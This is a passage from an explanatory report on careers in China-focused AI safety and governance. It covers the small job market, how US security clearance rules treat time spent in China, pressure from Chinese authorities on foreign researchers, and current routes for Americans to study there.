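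80,000 Hours now rates the AI version of this career more cautiously than the broader one. *China-related AI safety and governance* labels it "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", after what 80,000 Hours calls a shallow investigation. The broader guide from 2018, since renamed, is still labelled "Recommended". 80,000 Hours says that the median person on the AI path will probably have little impact. They would need to be in the right place when important decisions come up and have the judgement to improve them. AI would also have to bring large risks or benefits, and coordination between China and the West would have to be possible but not happen anyway. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path to people who suit it, because their impact could be very large if these conditions are met. It also argues that expertise on China leaves them with good alternatives otherwise.

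### The job market

Schneider is less optimistic about the alternatives. He says in both versions of his guide that more people want to do policy analysis than there are jobs, and that even experts on Chinese technology have trouble finding work. He tells readers that if something else would fulfil them, they "honestly probably should" do that. 80,000 Hours sponsored the 2025 version, so he had no obvious reason to put people off.

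In the 2022 version, ChinaTalk guessed that perhaps only thirty people outside government analysed Chinese technology for think tanks and research firms. It gave the same number three years later, which suggests that it had not revisited the estimate. At least one reader in the field had the same impression. If the estimate is roughly right and people stay in these jobs for five years on average, only about six jobs would open each year without growth in the field.

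80,000 Hours estimated that around 100 people worked full-time in 2021 on coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance. It guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them worked on this coordination. This estimate and the previous one cover different groups, and neither is a proper count, but the field is very small by either estimate.

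David Fishman, another contributor to Schneider's guide, seems to disagree with him. He writes that good China credentials are still rare for such an important subject, so even partial knowledge can lead to a respectable career. Both may be right, because an important subject can still have few people paid to study it. Fishman also warns that foreigners can easily overestimate themselves because Chinese people praise them for knowing a little. Ding did not have this problem at Peking University, where people made allowances for his friends who looked more American but not for him, although they also trusted him more with information.

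According to Schneider, employers fill most junior jobs through connections and unpaid internships. He says the surest way into a Washington think tank is to live in the city, take a master's degree at a local university and do as many internships as possible. Even then, a graduate may have to keep interning for $15 to $20 an hour before finding a permanent job. This route does little for a person's Chinese and does not help them stand out, so he recommends publishing regularly online, which people can also do from Beijing.

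Living in China therefore keeps people away from those who might hire them. The former journalist who recommended teaching English had seen many people struggle to build a career elsewhere after staying in China too long. The journalist said that employers who claimed to want knowledge of China really wanted it in addition to another skill, and that American employers rewarded networking in the United States "far more than they admit". These observations come from one anonymous reader, and Sheehan found a think-tank job after six years away, though he had spent those years publishing in English, so American employers could read his work. The reader advised newcomers to go to China early, return to the United States for a degree or a job, and go back to China once they have credentials and contacts. Toner already had credentials and contacts when she arrived in Beijing.

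## What time in China can cost, and how hard it is to get

Some of the jobs an analyst might want after living in China are in the US government, and many of those require a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. Americans considering study in China often fear that the stay will count against them. The published rules do not forbid such a stay, but it can make a clearance application slower and harder, mainly because of the people the applicant met there and the shortage of people who can vouch for that time.

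### What the rules say about foreign ties

Agencies across the executive branch decide security clearances using the same *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Security Executive Agent Directive 4, 2017). The guidelines cover 13 areas of possible concern, including debt and drug use. Officials weigh any concerns alongside everything else they know about the applicant, good and bad, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

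Guideline B, on foreign influence, matters most to someone coming back from Beijing. It addresses the risk that applicants have divided loyalties, or that somebody abroad could manipulate or pressure them. Its list of conditions that may disqualify a person includes contact with a foreign friend, relative or colleague, but only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. It also includes sharing a home with someone who creates such a risk, having large financial interests abroad, and failing to disclose a foreign association when required. Living or studying abroad is not on the list.

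Officials should also consider whether the country involved targets US citizens to get classified or sensitive information, and they have recent reasons to think that China does. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* that, according to prosecutors, fake consulting companies had persuaded American officials to sell sensitive government information. A friendship in Beijing is therefore likely to get more scrutiny than a similar one in Melbourne.

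Several things can reduce the concern. Contact may be too casual and infrequent to carry much risk. The friend's position may make it unlikely that the applicant would ever have to choose between the friend's interests and those of the United States. A former classmate who teaches literature is presumably less of a problem than one who has joined a ministry. Or the applicant may have such deep and long-standing ties at home that officials can expect them to choose the United States.

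Guideline L, on outside activities, lists any paid or voluntary work for a foreign government or organisation, so it would also cover an internship at a Chinese AI company. The concern is a conflict of interest. Giving up the work when security officials object counts in the applicant's favour.

### Why the time is hard to verify

An applicant with no worrying contacts can still have difficulty getting a clearance if investigators cannot confirm what they did. Under the directive, a period of six months or more in the last five years with no confirmation at all is a significant gap. The agency can then grant a clearance only by making an exception, called a deviation. Toner's nine months in Beijing would have been long enough to leave such a gap in an American applicant's record.

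William Henderson, a retired federal clearance investigator, writes in ClearanceJobs' *SEAD 4's Deviation Rule* (2026) that American investigators cannot work in foreign countries except on US military bases. In some allied countries, embassy staff can make limited checks through the local government, but he says this is hardly an option in China.

Henderson gives the example of several native-born Americans who came to him in 2025 wanting government jobs in AI policy or safety after four or five years in Britain, where they had studied at Oxford. They did not know that their absence alone could lead to a refusal, and he doubted that any agency would make an exception for a gap covering most of five years. So part of what people fear about China comes from a rule about living abroad, although gaps are easier to fill in Britain.

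Henderson advises applicants to stay in touch with US citizens who knew them abroad and have since come home. He also advises giving investigators those people's contact details and saying when and how often they met. He has never seen an investigation report that included a phone interview with a reference living abroad. Form instructions from the U.S. Department of State (2013) also ask for references now in the United States who can confirm what an applicant did overseas.

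The US-China Education Trust's *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026), a guide from a Washington non-profit that promotes educational exchange, recommends that travellers keep transcripts, itineraries, and visa and employment records, and keep track of Chinese bank accounts and sources of funding. This information is easy to record at the time but would be tedious to reconstruct years later.

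This advice conflicts with full immersion in Mandarin, because a student who avoids other foreigners may come home knowing no American who can confirm where they were. A few American classmates or a supervisor would solve much of the problem. Toner's recommendation to spend at least six months in the country creates another conflict, because a stay may by itself leave a significant gap once it reaches that length.

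According to the U.S. Department of State's *Frequently Asked Questions Security Clearance*, security clearance investigations may take several months, and longer for people who have lived overseas for extended periods. An applicant who cannot wait may have to take another job, even if the clearance would have been granted.

### Letting contacts lapse

Toner told Wiblin and Harris that she believed "close and ongoing contacts" with people from China were one of the biggest concerns in a security clearance application. She hoped that a person could live there and then not stay in touch with people they had met, and she believed that others had done this.

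Her view fits Guideline B, which treats casual and infrequent contact as less worrying. But she is Australian and had not worked in the US government, so she was describing the process as she understood it, not from experience. An applicant who lets a friendship lapse must still disclose it if the form asks. The directive treats deliberate omission as serious in itself, so an applicant who drops a friend and leaves them off the form may be worse off than one who lists a friend they still write to.

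Giving up these contacts is the larger loss, because an analyst goes to China partly to make them. If Toner had stopped talking to her friends at Tsinghua, she would have kept her 2018 impression of where machine learning students hoped to work but could not have asked them whether it was still true. An analyst who gave up such friendships could still read Chinese and would still know whom to follow. But someone who might want both a government job and a network in China should think about the conflict before going.

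Toner thought it a shame that many people who worked on China every day had spent little or no time there. She said they certainly did not travel there for work, because doing so caused trouble with their security clearances. She guessed that the United States had not struck the right balance, but said this was hard to judge without access to classified information.

### How much the fear is justified

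In 2025 the US-China Education Trust convened a working group to find out why so few Americans study in China. The group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, including universities, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its report, *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), found a widespread belief that studying in China prevents people from getting a security clearance. Government agencies told the group that this belief, and the prospect of a longer wait for clearance, made it harder to recruit people who knew the country.

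Rosie Levine, the trust's executive director, said there was no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances, according to The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026). But the working group's report contains no figures on how many applicants who had spent time in China did or did not get a clearance. The trust exists to promote exchange, and the US embassy in Beijing paid for the group's work, so both had reasons to want more students to go.

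Settling the question would require comparing how often applicants who had lived in China were refused with how often otherwise similar applicants were. No such comparison seems to be public, and one would still leave out people who never applied or who gave up while waiting.

The indirect evidence is mixed. According to the trust's travel guide, many people in the US government have spent meaningful time in China. But 80,000 Hours has heard that a background in China, and possibly even a visit, could rule someone out of some Western government jobs. Its warning about clearances cites Toner, so it is not independent of hers. 80,000 Hours concludes that the effect is uncertain and probably depends on what a person did in China. It expects former employees of foreign media to have less trouble than people who worked for organisations affiliated with the Chinese government, and warns that a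 job at Z.ai, Huawei or SenseTime, which all face American trade restrictions, might make it harder to get a clearance later.

There is better evidence about diplomats. For years the State Department attached "assignment restrictions" to some employees' clearances, which kept them from working on particular countries. The main purpose was to stop foreign intelligence agencies from targeting diplomats who worked on countries they had emigrated from or where they had family or financial ties, according to Politico's *State Department ends 'assignment restrictions' policy that some called discriminatory* (2023). Even after the department lifted more than 60% of the restrictions, Asian American employees were three times as likely as white colleagues to have one, The Foreign Service Journal reported in 2024.

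KEYT's *Asian American diplomats say discrimination holds them back* reports that in a 2020 survey by the department's Asian American Foreign Affairs Association, 70% of respondents thought the process was biased and 41% believed it contained errors. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the department's own data also show a large disparity. In March 2023 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, stopped new restrictions and let employees appeal existing ones.

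These diplomats already had clearances, and the restrictions mostly concerned family and origin rather than a year at a Chinese university. The restrictions show that officials have damaged careers by acting on foreign ties, and that Americans of Chinese descent have more reason to worry than others. For an applicant without family in China, a well-documented language course seems more likely to delay a clearance than to prevent one, but this judgement is based on the rules, not on data about outcomes.

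### Jobs that need no clearance

Whether someone needs a clearance depends on the job. The directive applies to people who need access to classified information or who hold positions in which they could seriously harm national security. Journalists, newsletter writers, most university researchers and many think tank analysts can study Chinese AI from published sources. 80,000 Hours suggests several options for people interested in AI and China, including technical safety research, advising an AI company on safety policy, think tank research and translation. It says these rarely have strict citizenship requirements, except where the job needs a clearance.

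Some jobs outside government are exceptions, because the directive also covers contractors, consultants and people working on grants. RAND, a think tank that does a lot of research for the US government, advises anyone considering a job that needs a clearance to read the guidelines in full. Applicants to other think tanks can ask whether the job involves classified work.

Analysts who give up on government work or cannot get a clearance may miss experience that would improve their work outside government, such as at a think tank. Toner told Wiblin and Harris she noticed a real difference between people who had worked in an agency and those who had not. She hoped CSET's research fellows would later take government positions.

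### Pressure from the Chinese side

Chinese authorities can also keep an analyst out, or make people less willing to talk. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed China scholars about this and received more than 500 responses. According to the US-China Education Trust's summary of the results, 26% of those who did archival research said an archive had denied them access. About 9% said they had been "invited to tea", a euphemism for questioning by the authorities, and 5% reported difficulty getting a visa.

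Scholars who reported difficulty with a visa were not necessarily refused one, and the survey relied on what they remembered and chose to report. It is also less informative about language students than about established researchers, who are more likely to request interviews or access to archives. The percentages may be out of date, since Greitens and Truex first published on the subject in 2020. They also found that uncertainty affected behaviour as much as formal restrictions did, because scholars often learned where the limits were from hints by local contacts.

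The working group heard from academic and government sources that incidents affecting American students and scholars remain "extremely rare". This could be consistent with the 9%, since the group gave no number and an awkward conversation over tea may not count as an incident. The trust's guide says that journalists are more likely than graduate students to be invited to tea, and that undergraduates rarely are.

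Before the pandemic, according to the guide, these meetings began with a text message and then a phone call. The student met officers off campus, usually from the Ministry of State Security. They asked the student to keep the meeting secret and asked about money troubles, apparently to judge whether the student might become an informant. The guide advises students to tell their university beforehand, refuse to sign any confidentiality agreement and write an account afterwards, which may help with a security clearance later. The working group says that Chinese intelligence has recruited American students in a few documented cases. Some students and academics have also received offers of unusually high pay for short essays, followed by growing demands. An AI analyst who writes for a living might easily mistake such an offer for ordinary freelance work.

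Detention is much less likely but far more serious. In June 2026 the authorities in Kunming detained an American who researched Myanmar, on suspicion of espionage, although a Chinese academic institution had invited the researcher. Exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, typically involve legal disputes or prominent political cases and rarely affect academics. China does not recognise dual nationality and treats anyone with a Chinese passport as a Chinese citizen. Someone who only studies Mandarin has little reason to expect trouble, but questions about military AI come close to the subjects that the guide calls most restricted.

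People in China who talk to foreign researchers also face risks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision* says that China's new anti-espionage law defines state secrets broadly and calls on the public to report suspicious activity. Chinese sources have become less willing to speak to foreigners alone or share data with them. The professors who avoided Toner's questions in 2018 might be more careful today, and a researcher who presses them could get them into trouble.

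Some analysts respond by censoring themselves. In 2019 Wiblin asked Toner whether her tweets supporting the protests in Hong Kong might lead China to refuse her a visa or might antagonise her contacts. She thought a record of criticism probably did reduce her chances of getting one, though she did not know by how much. She said anyone who wanted to spend a lot of time in China or work closely with Chinese experts would probably have to censor themselves a lot more. She did not expect either to be a huge part of her career, and she did not think access was worth staying silent about what the Communist Party was doing. She said she would keep posting about Hong Kong and the camps in Xinjiang.

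Toner's criticism did not keep her out of China permanently, since she got in for the Shanghai conference in 2025. Her choice would have been harder for someone whose work depended on interviews in Beijing. Even discreet analysts can lose access because of their employer. In March 2021, after European sanctions on Chinese officials, China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country.

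### Getting into China now

Far fewer Americans study in China now than when Toner was there. The working group says there were about 11,000 American students in China in 2019 and that there are now fewer than 2,000 a year, most of them undergraduates on short programmes. The PIE News reports 1,749 for the 2023/24 academic year and nearly 15,000 at the peak in 2011/12, so numbers had fallen by about a quarter before the pandemic. These figures cover study for credit and may miss graduates who enrol in a language course on their own.

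American public funding has largely disappeared. The US-China Education Trust reported in March 2026 that these programmes had closed during the pandemic and remained suspended or closed, at least for mainland China:

- Fulbright fellowships
- Boren awards, which paid for Elsa Kania's time in Beijing
- the Critical Language Scholarship
- the National Security Language Initiative for Youth
- the Peace Corps

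The loss of Boren awards also removes one of the more encouraging signs about clearances. 80,000 Hours had pointed out that the Boren programme, which is for aspiring federal employees, listed China among its preferred destinations. Students can still seek funding from universities and private foundations. Chinese scholarships are another option, but many Americans are reluctant to take them, and some universities restrict them.

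Many universities have also not reopened their China programmes or have moved them to Taiwan, and some states have passed laws that led public universities to cancel study trips. Money is not the only obstacle. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes how its author once invited five young scholars and scientists to a health forum, with the hosts paying all expenses. Two never replied, and the other three showed interest but declined within days.

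In November 2023 Xi Jinping set a goal of welcoming 50,000 Americans to China over five years. The subsidised trips that followed mostly bring school and college students for one to three weeks. The working group calls these trips meaningful opportunities but expects them to have no direct effect on the supply of China experts in the short or medium term. Students can find out on a trip whether they like the country enough to return, but the trips are too short for them to learn much Mandarin or form the kind of friendships Toner made. The hosts of government-sponsored tours also often choose what visitors see.

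For most students, the visa is a smaller problem than funding. According to the trust's guide, updated in August 2026, China has simplified applications for Americans since 2023, with lower fees and walk-in appointments, and still issues ten-year multiple-entry visas. These are the main ways for academic visitors to enter China:

| Way in | Stay | Suitable for | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
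| X1 student visa | Over 180 days | A degree or long course | Medical examination and residence permit after arrival |
| X2 student visa | Under 180 days | A semester or summer course | Admission papers from the host |
| F visa | Usually weeks to a few months | Research visits and exchanges | Invitation from the host |
| Visa-free transit | Up to 240 hours | Tourism, business, short exchanges | Onward travel to a third country or region |

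A student on a nine-month course like Toner's would normally need an X1 visa. The authorities often keep the student's passport for about 15 working days while they process the residence permit, and the student cannot leave mainland China during that time. All foreigners must register their address within 24 hours of arriving at it. Hotels and dormitories usually do this for them, but people in private homes have to do it themselves. China launched the K visa in October 2025 for engineers and scientists of any nationality who want to work rather than study.

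The US State Department lowered its travel warning for China from "reconsider travel" to "exercise increased caution" in November 2024, after China released three Americans in a prisoner exchange. Warnings can change quickly, so the current one may differ.

Since 15 September 2026, anyone who conceals relevant information or makes a false statement in a Chinese visa application can be banned from entering the country for one to five years. Previously, the application was usually just refused. The change matters to think tank staff because the form asks what kind of work the applicant does. In 2019, Toner believed her job at Georgetown put her in the category for NGO workers, which she considered one of three risky categories, along with those for journalists and religious workers. She said she might see whether another category fitted. An applicant who tries that now needs to be sure the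 category is accurate.
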